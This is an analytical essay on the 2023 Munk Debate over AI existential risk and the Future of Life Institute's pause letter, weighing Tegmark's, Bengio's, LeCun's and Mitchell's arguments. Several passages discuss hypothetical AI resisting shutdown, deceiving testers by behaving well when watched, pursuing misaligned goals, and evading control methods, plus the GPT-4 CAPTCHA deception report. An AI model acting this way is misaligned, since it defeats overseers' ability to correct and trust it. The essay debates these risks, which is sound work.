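# Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun on slowing AI: the 2023 Munk Debate

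## The pause letter, the Toronto debate and the audience vote

On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers met at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto to debate whether AI research and development poses an existential threat (also called an existential risk), meaning a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, argued that it does. Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, disagreed. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a series that the mining entrepreneur Peter Munk and the moderator Rudyard Griffiths founded in 2008. The audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains votes wins.

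Three months before the Toronto debate, Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had called on AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and LeCun had rejected the idea within days. The debate therefore brought together a leading advocate of slowing AI and one of the idea's best-known critics. The audience voted on a different question, however, so the result does not show whether they supported a pause.

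### The letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, and the press picked it up a week later. Its central request was that all AI laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

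The institute also proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough to make any compliant system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would work on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and better aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their makers or users intend. The proposals for policymakers included dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

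The proposed pause was not a halt in AI research, as the institute wrote in the letter itself. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, added that systems already on the market could stay in use and that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". But the organisers of the Toronto debate described the request more broadly. Griffiths, introducing Tegmark in interviews that The Hub (2023), a Canadian outlet, published after the event, spoke of a moratorium on "AI research and development". The event listing, Munk Debates' *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described a moratorium on language models "like ChatGPT", which would have included products the institute had expressly exempted.

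The letter did not define its threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, admitted he was unsure what would count. In its FAQ, the institute said that the total computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a fixed amount, but it did not specify that amount. It also conceded that the governance measures on its list would take longer than six months to put in place.

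Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Two days later the number had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and by 5 May the institute had 27,565. The signatories included Tegmark, Bengio, the physicist John Hopfield, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. A few people at Google, DeepMind and Microsoft signed in the first days, but nobody from OpenAI did.

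Elon Musk got most of the headlines, and the Munk Debates listing describes Tegmark as spearheading the letter with him. But the institute says its staff wrote the text in consultation with experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations, and that the other signatories first learned of the letter when asked to sign it. Reuters described Musk's foundation as a major donor to the institute. Five days before the debate, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported him saying that he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause.

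The letter leaked before its embargo ended, and the institute acknowledged that some people had maliciously added names that did not belong on the list of signatories. Reuters found four AI experts who were unhappy that the institute had cited their work to support its case.

LeCun first responded with a tweet: "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." Yao (2023) noted on 30 March, in *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI*, that he had deleted it. He gave a fuller answer in an online conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said that delaying research and development struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism", and that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Research and development, too, is a wider target than the one the institute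 had named, though this difference will not much reassure someone who counts training a frontier model as research.

### Four debaters and one motion

Two of the four debaters, Bengio and LeCun, had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton. They won it for their work on deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that underlies modern AI. By 2023 Bengio was scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. LeCun, best known for networks that recognise images, worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and was a professor at New York University. He and Bengio had been friends since the 1980s.

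Tegmark had come to AI from cosmology. At MIT he used methods from physics to study biological and artificial intelligence. He was president of the Future of Life Institute and had written *Life 3.0*, a book about a future with advanced AI. Mitchell worked on abstraction and analogy-making, two abilities in which she thought machines fell well short of people. She had written *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* for general readers.

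Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Griffiths had deliberately set a high standard, and told Mitchell so beforehand. For the debate he used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Mitchell, in her interview with Griffiths, had described the term more narrowly, as something that would "essentially kill off all of humanity".

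Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-generated summary of the recording, gives the running order. Tegmark opened, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell, with six minutes each. Tegmark spoke about superhuman AI, meaning AI that does better than people at essentially all intellectual tasks. LeCun spent part of his time presenting objective-driven AI, his proposed design for systems that plan their actions to meet set objectives within built-in safety constraints. Three-minute rebuttals came next, then about 40 minutes of moderated discussion, and then closing statements, apparently in reverse order, which would have given Tegmark the last word. Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition only after the rebuttals, so the audience had cast its first vote without it.

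The motion also set no time limit and no threshold of probability. A person who expected dangerous AI in 2150 could vote yes, although much of the discussion concerned the next 5 to 20 years. Tegmark used the lack of a threshold in his closing, telling the audience that even a small chance was enough for a yes, while LeCun maintained that the risk was negligible. Two people who both put the chance at one in a thousand could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

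### A threat is not a policy

The audience did not vote on whether laboratories should pause, but the speakers kept returning to policy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who sided with Tegmark and Bengio, wrote five days later that all four debaters and the moderator often switched from whether the threat exists to which policies would be good or bad, and that none of them seemed to notice.

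The recording supports what he said. LeCun's opening included a plea for "open source" AI, by which the debaters meant models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, now called open-weight models. Whether companies should release such models is a policy question. In his rebuttal, Bengio moved from the danger itself to the need for governments to step in where a company's interests differ from society's.

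Byrnes's own views are a good reason to keep the questions apart. He considered existential risk from AI a very big problem but was weakly against the proposed ban on large training runs. In its letter, the institute lists propaganda and job losses before loss of control over civilisation, and someone worried only about the first two could just as coherently have signed it and then voted no in Toronto. In its FAQ, the institute told readers who thought human-level AI was hype "That's OK" and pointed to the harm that bad actors could already do.

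### The vote

The audience voted by phone before the first speech, with 67% for the motion and 33% against. Griffiths then asked whether they might change their minds depending on what they heard, and 92% said they might. He called that extraordinary and possibly a record for the series, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023), a post by a supporter of Tegmark's side who went through the video soon after the event.

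The voting page would not load for the second vote, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands. He does not seem to have seen a clear majority. Von Wendt counted the hands of the people behind the stage, the only ones the camera showed well, and got almost a tie. Griffiths declared a draw for the time being and told the audience that all ticket buyers would receive a ballot by email within 24 hours.

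Reports of the result differ. Von Wendt first gave it as 61% to 39%, based on the end of the video. A reader of his post then quoted the organiser's updated page, which had 64% for the motion and 36% against. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a post on a technology blog, reported the following week that the sceptics had won by gaining 4%. The organiser's page now names LeCun and Mitchell's side as the winner and lists a swing of minus 3% (the change in a side's share of the vote between the start and the end).

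The correct result is 64% to 36%. The organiser gave this figure after the email ballot, and it fits the official swing, whereas 61% would have meant a swing of 6 points. Rounding probably explains the stray figure of 4 points. If the unrounded shares were 67.4% and 63.7%, the organiser would have printed 67 and 64, but the actual difference would have been 3.7 points. The whole numbers are compatible with any true swing between about 2 and 4 points.

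LeCun and Mitchell therefore won under the rules of the series, although nearly two thirds of those who answered still sided with Tegmark and Bengio. How many people were persuaded is harder to tell. Munk Debates (2023) wrote in a notice on 28 June that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but this treats the net change in the vote as a count of the people who switched. If one voter in ten on each side had switched, for example, the yes share would have fallen from 67% to 63.6%, which rounds to the published 64%. Ten percent of the audience would have changed their minds and the two teams would have been equally persuasive, but the sceptics would still have won because the other side had twice as many votes to lose.

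The number of email ballots matters too, but the organisers appear never to have published it. If each vote had drawn 1,000 ballots and the two were independent random samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.67 × 0.33/1000 + 0.64 × 0.36/1000), or about 2.1 points. The 95% margin would then be about 4 points, larger than the 3-point swing. But many of the same people presumably voted twice, so the samples were probably not independent. If exactly the same 1,000 people had voted both times and a tenth of them had switched, the margin would shrink to about 2 points and the swing would exceed it.

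No such formula can account for people who never answered the email. Even if nobody had changed their mind, the result would again have been 64% to 36% if 57% of the no voters and 50% of the yes voters had returned the ballot. A gap like that seems entirely possible when one side has just heard that the contest is a draw and wants to win. The ballot also went to ticket buyers, so people who came on someone else's booking may have had no second vote.

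In *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), the organisers, Munk Debates, described the debate as sold out. The people in the hall had paid to spend a Thursday evening listening to an argument about AI, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Two thirds of the audience thought the threat was real before the debate began.

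## Tegmark's case for slowing AI development

Tegmark's opening statement in Toronto was about the threat itself. To get his whole argument for slowing AI, one has to add his interview with Griffiths in The Hub. Together they give five steps:

1. Technology's power to do damage keeps growing.
2. People can learn from their mistakes with a technology only as long as they survive each one.
3. Superhuman AI could lead to a mistake that humanity does not survive.
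4. Knowledge of how to control AI, and rules for using it, lag behind what AI can do.
5. Developers should therefore hold back capability until control and regulation catch up.

In Video Highlight's summary of the debate, Tegmark describes how technology's "blast radius" has grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, and argues that a mistake with superhuman AI could wipe out humanity. LeCun had written on Twitter that engineers could make AI safe by gradually refining it. Tegmark replied that this may work for weaker technologies but not for one this powerful.

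The last two steps come from the interview. Tegmark told Griffiths that AI's power had grown faster than expected and the wisdom to manage it had grown more slowly than expected, and that he had called for a pause "so we can catch up with regulation". He said thinkers had for years advised against connecting powerful systems to the internet, teaching them to code or teaching them to manipulate people, but companies under commercial pressure had gone ahead anyway. He also cited people who expected superhuman AI within two years, or even one. His conclusion depends on the danger being near, because a six-month pause would achieve little if it were fifty years away.

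He expanded on the point about mistakes in November 2025, in a podcast debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. In the transcript, The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he says that people had fire before fire engines and cars before seat belts, and that learning in this order served them well. But with hydrogen bombs, he says, governments don't wait for a nuclear winter before writing the rules. Tegmark thinks superhuman AI is even more dangerous, because he expects about 1% of Americans to survive even the worst nuclear war.

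The history of weapons adds little to this argument about AI, because bombs became more destructive by design. In *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, MLST's podcast review of the debate, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected that Tegmark gave no credible mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. He did list what a superhuman system could do, such as persuading and hiring people, starting companies, building robots, and improving itself and sharing each new skill with other systems. A system with all those abilities could plainly do terrible damage, but he did not show that the fatal mistake would come before people had learned from smaller ones how to avoid it. LeCun based much of his reply on that gap.

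### Three routes to disaster

Tegmark came closer to explaining how superhuman AI could destroy humanity or push it aside when he described three ways this could happen. He gave all three both on stage and in the interview.

Tegmark used the term "rogue AI" for a system that relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't quite match the goal of the people who gave it. Such a system could do harm without hating anyone. Tegmark told Griffiths that people cut down rainforest to make money and drove the species living there extinct as a by-product. Mitchell called the scenario a fallacy, because a machine smarter than people in every respect would have the common sense to know that nobody who asked it to fix the climate wanted humanity gone. But a system could understand what people want and still pursue something else. One of the debaters, apparently Tegmark, argued on stage that more intelligence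 would only have made Hitler worse.

Bengio argued that even goals that look harmless could lead to trouble. A machine that is switched off cannot achieve anything, so staying on is a useful subgoal for almost any task, and a capable enough machine might resist people who tried to stop it. He argued that people might survive this and still lose control of their future. Mitchell doubted the evidence that AI systems already schemed. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots) and lied to the worker. She told Griffiths that she had looked into the case and found that a human had suggested the idea and typed everything in. Her correction is fair, but Bengio's argument was about much more capable systems and did not depend on the CAPTCHA story.

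Tegmark warned of malicious use, the danger posed by an AI that obeys its owner completely. He thought some of the people who commit mass shootings in the United States would tell a superintelligent AI to kill as many people as possible. Mitchell told Griffiths that this was the only plausible one of the scenarios, but she did not consider it an existential threat, because information on making weapons is already online and an attacker would have to get past many layers of institutions and technology.

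Tegmark considered the remaining danger the most obvious and found it odd that people rarely discussed it. He argued that companies that keep human workers, and then human chief executives, would lose to companies that use AI, and that armies with human generals and countries with human governments would lose in the same way. People would voluntarily hand over control, one sensible decision at a time, until the economy no longer needed them. Mitchell saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough for this in the near future, and her side pointed out that people had adapted to writing and to calculators. Tegmark's side answered that people could move to mental work when machines outdid their muscles, but superhuman AI would leave them no other kind of work to move to.

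A pause would help most with the risk of rogue AI, because researchers would have six more months to work on alignment while the most powerful systems stayed as they were, although nobody could promise results in that time. If laboratories kept buying chips during the pause, they could make up some of the lost time afterwards.

Progress on alignment does not stop malicious users, because they want an AI that does exactly as it is told. A pause would only postpone their access to a stronger system. Governments could use the delay to restrict access, or to guard the points where a digital plan becomes a physical weapon. Ball favours the second approach, for example by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for pathogens.

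Competition is the hardest of the three to address with a temporary pause. If every laboratory took part, none would have to fear its rivals during the pause, but the same pressures would return when it ended. Companies could also keep replacing staff with GPT-4 during the pause, since the pause letter did not cover existing products.

Bengio argued on stage that machines as clever as people might be a few years or a few decades away, and that society had to begin its safety measures and social adaptation before they arrived. If laws and institutions take five years to build and the machines take five years to arrive, waiting even one year for proof is too long. A six-month pause would then be useful mainly as a head start on those laws and institutions.

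### The burden of proof

In his rebuttal, Tegmark noted that 67% of the audience already saw a threat and asked the other side for extraordinary evidence that there was none. An audience majority is a weak reason to shift the burden of proof, but he gave a better one later in the discussion, when he compared AI with medicine. A drug company has to persuade a regulator that a new medicine is safe before selling it, and he wanted developers of powerful AI to do the same, so that critics would no longer have to prove the danger. He has continued to use the comparison. In a discussion of AI ethics reported in Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, he contrasted drug testing with the near absence of oversight for AI "girlfriends" offered to children.

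Mitchell had said in her opening statement that there was no scientific evidence that AI research posed an existential threat, and that people should not restrict a technology on speculation. She compared such restrictions to halting vaccines because of unfounded fears, and warned that science, health care and education would lose the benefits. Bengio replied in his rebuttal with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary object in space whose existence nobody can disprove. He said there was no evidence for the teapot, but plenty that AI systems keep getting better.

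Vaccines are an awkward example for Mitchell because manufacturers must test them in trials before selling them. Those trials are a large part of why fears about approved vaccines are unfounded. Nobody has comparable data showing whether superhuman AI would be safe or dangerous.

But the drug analogy does not prove the motion. The burden of proof determines how a regulator should act when the facts are uncertain. A drug that fails to win approval may still be harmless, and likewise, a developer's failure to prove an AI safe would not show that it threatened humanity.

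The analogy does not lead directly to a pause either. Chemists can invent and study a compound in the laboratory long before they need approval to sell it, whereas the pause letter would have stopped training runs. A rule modelled on drug approval could even satisfy LeCun, who objected to regulating research but not products. To justify stopping a training run, Tegmark also has to argue that a system may be dangerous before anyone sells it. By 2025 he had better comparisons for that. He told Ball that MIT would not let him start plutonium research on a promise to be careful, and that biologists who make viruses more dangerous to study them need special facilities and prior approval. He saw AI that improves AI as the digital equivalent.

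In the same debate, Ball raised a similar objection to Scarfe and Foster's, that nobody had shown how extinction would work mechanically. Tegmark answered with thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects its makers had not foreseen. He argued that a company can test for harm without first understanding the cause. But he got the history wrong. He spoke of more than 100,000 American babies, while the usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide. Very few of them were American because a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his own version does. A harder problem for him is that doctors can stop a drug trial after the first bad results, while testing a superhuman system could itself cause the disaster.

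### "Not zero percent"

*Munk Debate on AI*, a short forum commentary, quotes Tegmark's test for the motion: "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." By that test, LeCun conceded the motion when he called the risk negligible, since a negligible risk is still above zero. But a particle collider would also count as an existential threat, because no physicist can put the chance of disaster at exactly zero. The wording of the motion perhaps allowed Tegmark's reading, but a nonzero risk fails as an argument for a pause, and he plainly believed something much stronger.

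In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt tried to list each speaker's estimate of the existential risk from AI. He lists Tegmark's as over 10% and LeCun's as about the same as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which he says Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million. These figures are one viewer's notes and give no time spans, and neither number appears in Video Highlight's summary of the recording. Von Wendt had also listed 10% to 50% for Bengio, who replied in the comments that this range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little about AI safety.

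The gap between Tegmark's figure and LeCun's depends heavily on the time span each covers. One in 100 million is roughly the yearly chance of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs, so Tegmark may have meant it per year. Over a century it would come to about 1 in a million. If Tegmark's own figure also covered a century, it would be 100,000 times LeCun's, rather than the 10 million times given by comparing the bare numbers.

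Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on more than the size of the risk. Let p be the chance of extinction without a pause, r the share of that chance that the pause removes, N the number of people alive and D the number of lives that the delay costs. Counting only the lives of people now living, a pause is worthwhile if

p × r × N > D.

Suppose the pause removes one hundredth of the risk. If p is 10% and 8 billion people are alive, it saves 8 million lives on average. If p is 1 in a million, even a pause that removed the entire risk would save only 8,000 on average.

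The harm from delay is harder to estimate. Tegmark told Ball that self-driving cars could soon save over a million lives a year. The 2023 pause would not have affected them, but if it had delayed something equally valuable by six months, D would be about 500,000. A pause that removed one hundredth of the risk would then break even at a p of about 0.6%. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Tegmark does, will accept a much lower threshold. But r could be negative, for example if careful laboratories stopped and careless ones caught up. In that case, a higher estimate of the danger would be a reason against the pause.

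### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it described as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". According to The Cognitive Revolution, the prohibition should remain until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Tegmark named the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice among the signatories. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu also signed.

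The 2023 pause would have ended after six months, regardless of what anyone had learned by then. The 2025 statement's prohibition on superintelligence has no end date, and Tegmark told Ball that waiting 20 years for safe superintelligence would be much better than racing to build it in three. But the prohibition covers far fewer systems. By a definition that Tegmark helped write, GPT-4, the pause letter's threshold, was 27% of the way to artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across the board), and GPT-5 was 57%. The 2025 statement would have allowed GPT-5, which the 2023 letter would have delayed. Tegmark wants companies to go "full steam ahead" with tools that people can control, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold.

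Tegmark defended the prohibition against Ball in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, released on 21 November 2025. Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably catch useful systems, such as one that solved major open problems in mathematics without threatening anybody. He also argued that researchers can only find out whether such a system is safe by building at least parts of it. Ball thought a ban would leave that work to one officially approved group, and that this monopoly would itself be dangerous.

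Tegmark replied that a law need not mention superintelligence. It could sort AI systems into risk classes, as regulators do with drugs, and require companies to satisfy independent experts that the harms were acceptably small. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators set standards for a plane's parts and how companies make them, rather than requiring proof that the plane will never crash. Tegmark answered that builders of nuclear reactors have to show by calculation that a meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years. The comparison exposes a weakness in his plan, because engineers understand how reactors fail and can calculate the risk. Tegmark accepted that nobody could yet make such a case for superintelligence, and was content for its development to wait.

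The host, Liron Shapira, thought the whole disagreement came down to their estimates of doom. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies remained free to release superintelligence without anything like an FDA for AI. He cited a calculation with three MIT students in which a popular method of control failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That result covers only one method. His 90% also assumes that governments do nothing, and he did not expect that, so it does not show an increase from the 10% in Toronto. Ball said 0.01%, and later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously.

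Shapira was only partly right. A higher estimate might well make Ball accept more regulation, but it would not address his fear that established industries would use a licensing body to block competition from AI, or that a small ruling class would end up controlling the technology. It also would not settle whether other countries would join. Tegmark expects China to forbid superintelligence out of self-interest, because the Communist Party would not let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence included a story from Elon Musk about how glum Chinese officials looked when Musk told them that a superintelligence would end up running China. That is weak evidence for a policy that, by Tegmark's own account of competition, works only if every serious competitor stops.

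Ball remarked at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the prohibition itself. Tegmark's licensing scheme would have much the same effect for now, since no company could pass the test. Later, however, a panel of experts could license a superintelligent system that most of the public did not want, whereas the 2025 statement would keep it illegal until the public agreed.

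## LeCun's case against a pause

LeCun gave his fullest response to the pause letter in his April 2023 conversation with Ng. Between them, they argued that a pause would be unnecessary, unenforceable, and harmful.

LeCun was the main one to argue that a pause was unnecessary. He had no doubt that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within a few decades, but he thought it premature to discuss their safety when nobody had a blueprint for such a machine. He asked how anyone could design seat belts for a car that didn't exist. On Twitter that spring he wrote that until someone had a half-credible design, people were "discussing the sex of angels". He did not accept GPT-4 as a blueprint. He said a person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to get through the trillion or so words that such a system learns from, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20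 hours.

Ng alone argued that a pause was unenforceable. He thought rival laboratories and countries would not agree to slow down, and that a law forcing them to would be terrible innovation policy. But LeCun did predict that other developers would soon match OpenAI, which would make a voluntary pause among a few companies harder to sustain.

Ng and LeCun both thought a pause would do harm. Ng said it would mean losing uses of AI in education and health care, in remarks that VentureBeat wrongly credited to LeCun. LeCun argued that stopping research would deprive engineers of knowledge they could use to make AI safer. He compared the pause to the Ottoman Empire's resistance to the printing press, which he said had turned the empire into an intellectual backwater. But the institute was asking for a six-month pause, whereas the Ottomans had no Turkish-language press until the 1720s, nearly three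 centuries after Gutenberg.

LeCun also weakened his charge of obscurantism later in the same conversation. He said OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development rather than research. By that description, the pause letter mostly targeted work he was willing to see governments regulate. He still disagreed about timing. When a listener asked what would justify a pause, he answered that if a small trial revealed real harm, the developer should stop deploying that product, but research should continue.

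Video Highlight's summary of the Toronto debate mentions a pause once, in an account of the sceptics' position that names no speaker. According to that account, the risk was negligible and development could therefore continue under suitable controls, which amounts to claiming that a pause is unnecessary. Mitchell's warning about the lost benefits of AI comes close to claiming that a pause would do harm, but the summary doesn't cover whether anyone could enforce one.

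### Turbojets and mice

LeCun told Griffiths before the debate that asking for safe human-level AI in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Frank Whittle filed his turbojet patent in January 1930, and his first engine did not run until 1937. Decades of engineering then made jets so reliable that people fly without worrying about them. LeCun expected similarly arduous engineering to make AI safe.

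On stage, LeCun said engineers would first build a system about as clever as a mouse, check that it behaved properly, and only then build a cleverer one. They would run it in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from other computers, and could always turn it off. He told Griffiths that a machine that became superintelligent the moment someone switched it on was science fiction. If engineers never found a way to make such a machine safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it".

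Bengio replied that anyone who proposes ways to make AI safe has accepted that there is a problem. Byrnes later explained the misunderstanding with an analogy: fires rarely spread through modern cities, so an outside observer can call the danger small, but it is small because the fire chief takes it extremely seriously. Bengio's reply works well against LeCun's position on the motion but is a weaker argument for a pause, because someone can accept that the problem exists and still think engineers will solve it by building systems.

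LeCun's plan is closer to Tegmark's than either man acknowledged. A developer who won't go beyond mouse-level AI until it passes its tests accepts that capability must sometimes wait for safety. The two men disagreed about whether the tests would give enough warning. Unlike a jet engine, a sufficiently capable AI might behave better because it is being watched. A mouse-level system could not deceive its testers, so its good behaviour would be poor evidence about a system that could.

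They also disagreed about who should decide to stop. LeCun trusted developers, arguing that people wouldn't want dangerous machines, so only a malicious person would gain from building them. According to The Hub, he cited the nuclear-powered cars that engineers considered in the 1950s and Project Orion, an American plan for nuclear-powered rockets. He said both were abandoned because they were too dangerous. But Orion is an odd example of developers choosing to stop, since it ended partly because governments had agreed in 1963 to ban nuclear explosions in space.

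Bengio answered that what is profitable for a company may be bad for society. He pointed to fossil fuel companies that had hidden the damage they did. Drivers happily bought petrol for a century because most of the harm fell on other people. LeCun's argument works for products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as aircraft, but a company that released an unsafe superhuman AI would put everyone at risk.

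### Objective-driven AI

LeCun thought people wrongly assumed that an intelligent machine would want power. He told Griffiths that humans, chimpanzees and baboons seek dominance because they evolved in social hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no such desire. Even among humans, he said, the smartest are generally not the ones who want to lead. He had made the argument in a 2019 article with Tony Zador, and concluded that people could build machines with no urge to dominate.

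Tegmark replied that it was naive to expect a machine to care about people merely because it was smart. Both claims can be true, since a system might neither want to rule people nor care about them. It could still resist being switched off, as Bengio feared, in order to pursue some other goal. LeCun therefore has to show that engineers can choose the right goals, and he proposed objective-driven AI as a way to do so.

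An LLM produces its answer a word or so at a time, and its developers train it to make harmful answers unlikely. An objective-driven system would compare possible actions before taking any of them. Its central part is a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system acts in a certain way. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported, LeCun explained that a system with such a model can use it to plan. Put simply, if s is the present state of the world and a is a possible plan, the model f predicts the resulting state s′ = f(s, a). The system then looks for the plan that

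minimises T(s′), subject to G(s′) ≤ 0,

where T measures how far the result falls short of the task and G measures how far it breaks the safety rules.

Suppose someone asks a household robot for coffee. T is large while the cup is in the kitchen and zero once it's on the table. The fastest route might require pushing past a child, so G includes a limit on how hard the robot may touch a person. The robot's model predicts that this route would exceed the limit, so it takes a slower one. LeCun also suggested on stage that engineers could hardwire something like emotions, including empathy, into the objectives.

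This design is attractive because every plan must pass the safety check, however the user words the request, whereas a clever prompt can sometimes get around an LLM's training. But nobody had built an objective-driven system with human-level abilities. LeCun admitted this to Griffiths, saying "we don't know if it works", and a few sentences later said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

Byrnes considered this the biggest source of his disagreement with LeCun. He thought the design would produce human-level AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for people, and that alignment remained an unsolved technical problem. The coffee example shows some of the difficulty. Engineers can measure how hard a robot pushes someone, but nobody knows how to write a formula that detects whether it is manipulating a person or leaving humanity worse off. The AI's predictions may also be wrong.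 A planner that searches millions of options will tend to find ones that look safe only because of a mistake in its model or rules, and a more powerful planner will find more of them.

LeCun compared setting goals for machines to passing laws, which societies use to align people's interests with the common good. But legislators can close a loophole after someone exploits it because the state is stronger than the offender. Engineers could correct a mouse-level machine in the same way, but they might have to get the rules right beforehand for a superhuman one.

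### Defenders and open models

LeCun accepted that bad people would use AI, but he argued that good people would have more powerful systems because they were more numerous and better funded. His example was social media, where AI already removed much of the terrorist propaganda and hate speech. He seems to have conceded that attackers sometimes have the advantage, but he saw no reason to think they always would with AI.

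Byrnes returned to alignment in his reply, arguing that if nobody knows how to make a powerful AI that does what its owners want, the good people will have no powerful good AI to defend them. Another weakness of the social media example is that Meta owns the platform, sees every post and can delete any of them. A government trying to stop an engineered virus has none of those advantages.

When Tegmark pressed him on malicious users, LeCun asked why he wasn't worried that some of his nuclear physics students "could be baby Hitlers". The wording comes from LeCun's later account, in an archive of his posts on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. It's a good question for anyone who treats knowledge itself as a weapon, but one reason not to worry is that a physics student still needs uranium or plutonium, which governments guard closely. LeCun made a similar point about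 biological weapons that autumn, writing that an LLM might save someone a little time compared with a search engine but could not do the hard laboratory work. His argument therefore depends on AI not helping much with the practical steps, which is less plausible for the superhuman system Tegmark had in mind.

LeCun also told the Toronto audience that future AI should resemble Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing to and checking it. He argued that open systems would be more transparent and that people would have better reason to trust them. Bengio, however, feared that if the recipe or the trained parameters of a highly intelligent machine became available, somebody could use them to defeat computer security or manipulate people online.

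Openness is in tension with LeCun's claim about defenders. If the best models are open, attackers have them too, and defenders must rely on having more computers and more people. Defenders could instead keep better models to themselves, but those models would then be closed.

### Mitchell's separate case

Mitchell and LeCun agreed that LLMs would not reach human-level intelligence, but on little else about the future. According to Byrnes, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years through other research, including his own. Mitchell expected his research to fail too. She said people had wrongly predicted superintelligent machines since the 1950s and 1960s. She also said human intelligence was adapted to human bodies, needs and societies, and that a system that learned from human data still lacked basic parts of it.

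One speaker compared the disagreement to a boat heading for a waterfall. Bengio feared the drop, and Mitchell doubted that there was a waterfall. Another attitude, which sounds like LeCun's, was that the crew would find a solution when they got closer. If Mitchell is right, a pause is pointless for preventing extinction. LeCun's position implies that a pause is premature, so it could turn into support for one if the danger began approaching faster.

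Mitchell and LeCun also had different reasons for expecting a highly intelligent machine to behave well. Mitchell relied on common sense, which she expected any machine smarter than people to have. If understanding what people meant were enough, LeCun's safety constraints would be largely unnecessary. Byrnes answered that "common sense" covers both knowing facts, such as that mice are smaller than elephants, and caring about rules, such as that one shouldn't murder a friend for his belongings. High-functioning sociopaths know the rules but don't care about them, and he expected the same of AI unless researchers found a way to prevent it.

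Mitchell argued in her opening and closing statements that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms such as misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that by this logic any cause distracts from others, as climate change does from obesity. He also thought the problems overlapped, since the difficulty of seeing inside large models makes both recommendation algorithms and future AI harder to control. Mitchell was also assuming that the motion was false. If AI has more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 50 years, as Byrnes believed, it deserves attention even if other causes receive somewhat less. He conceded that donations and careers devoted to one cause are unavailable to others. Mitchell's objection is strongest on this point, but acting on it would still require an estimate of the risk.

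### LeCun's position since 2023

Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight LLM, less than four weeks after the debate. LeCun had argued hard for the release inside the company, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, so in Toronto he was not simply repeating his employer's policy. In September he defended the free exchange of research, code and trained models before a US Senate committee, NYU reported.

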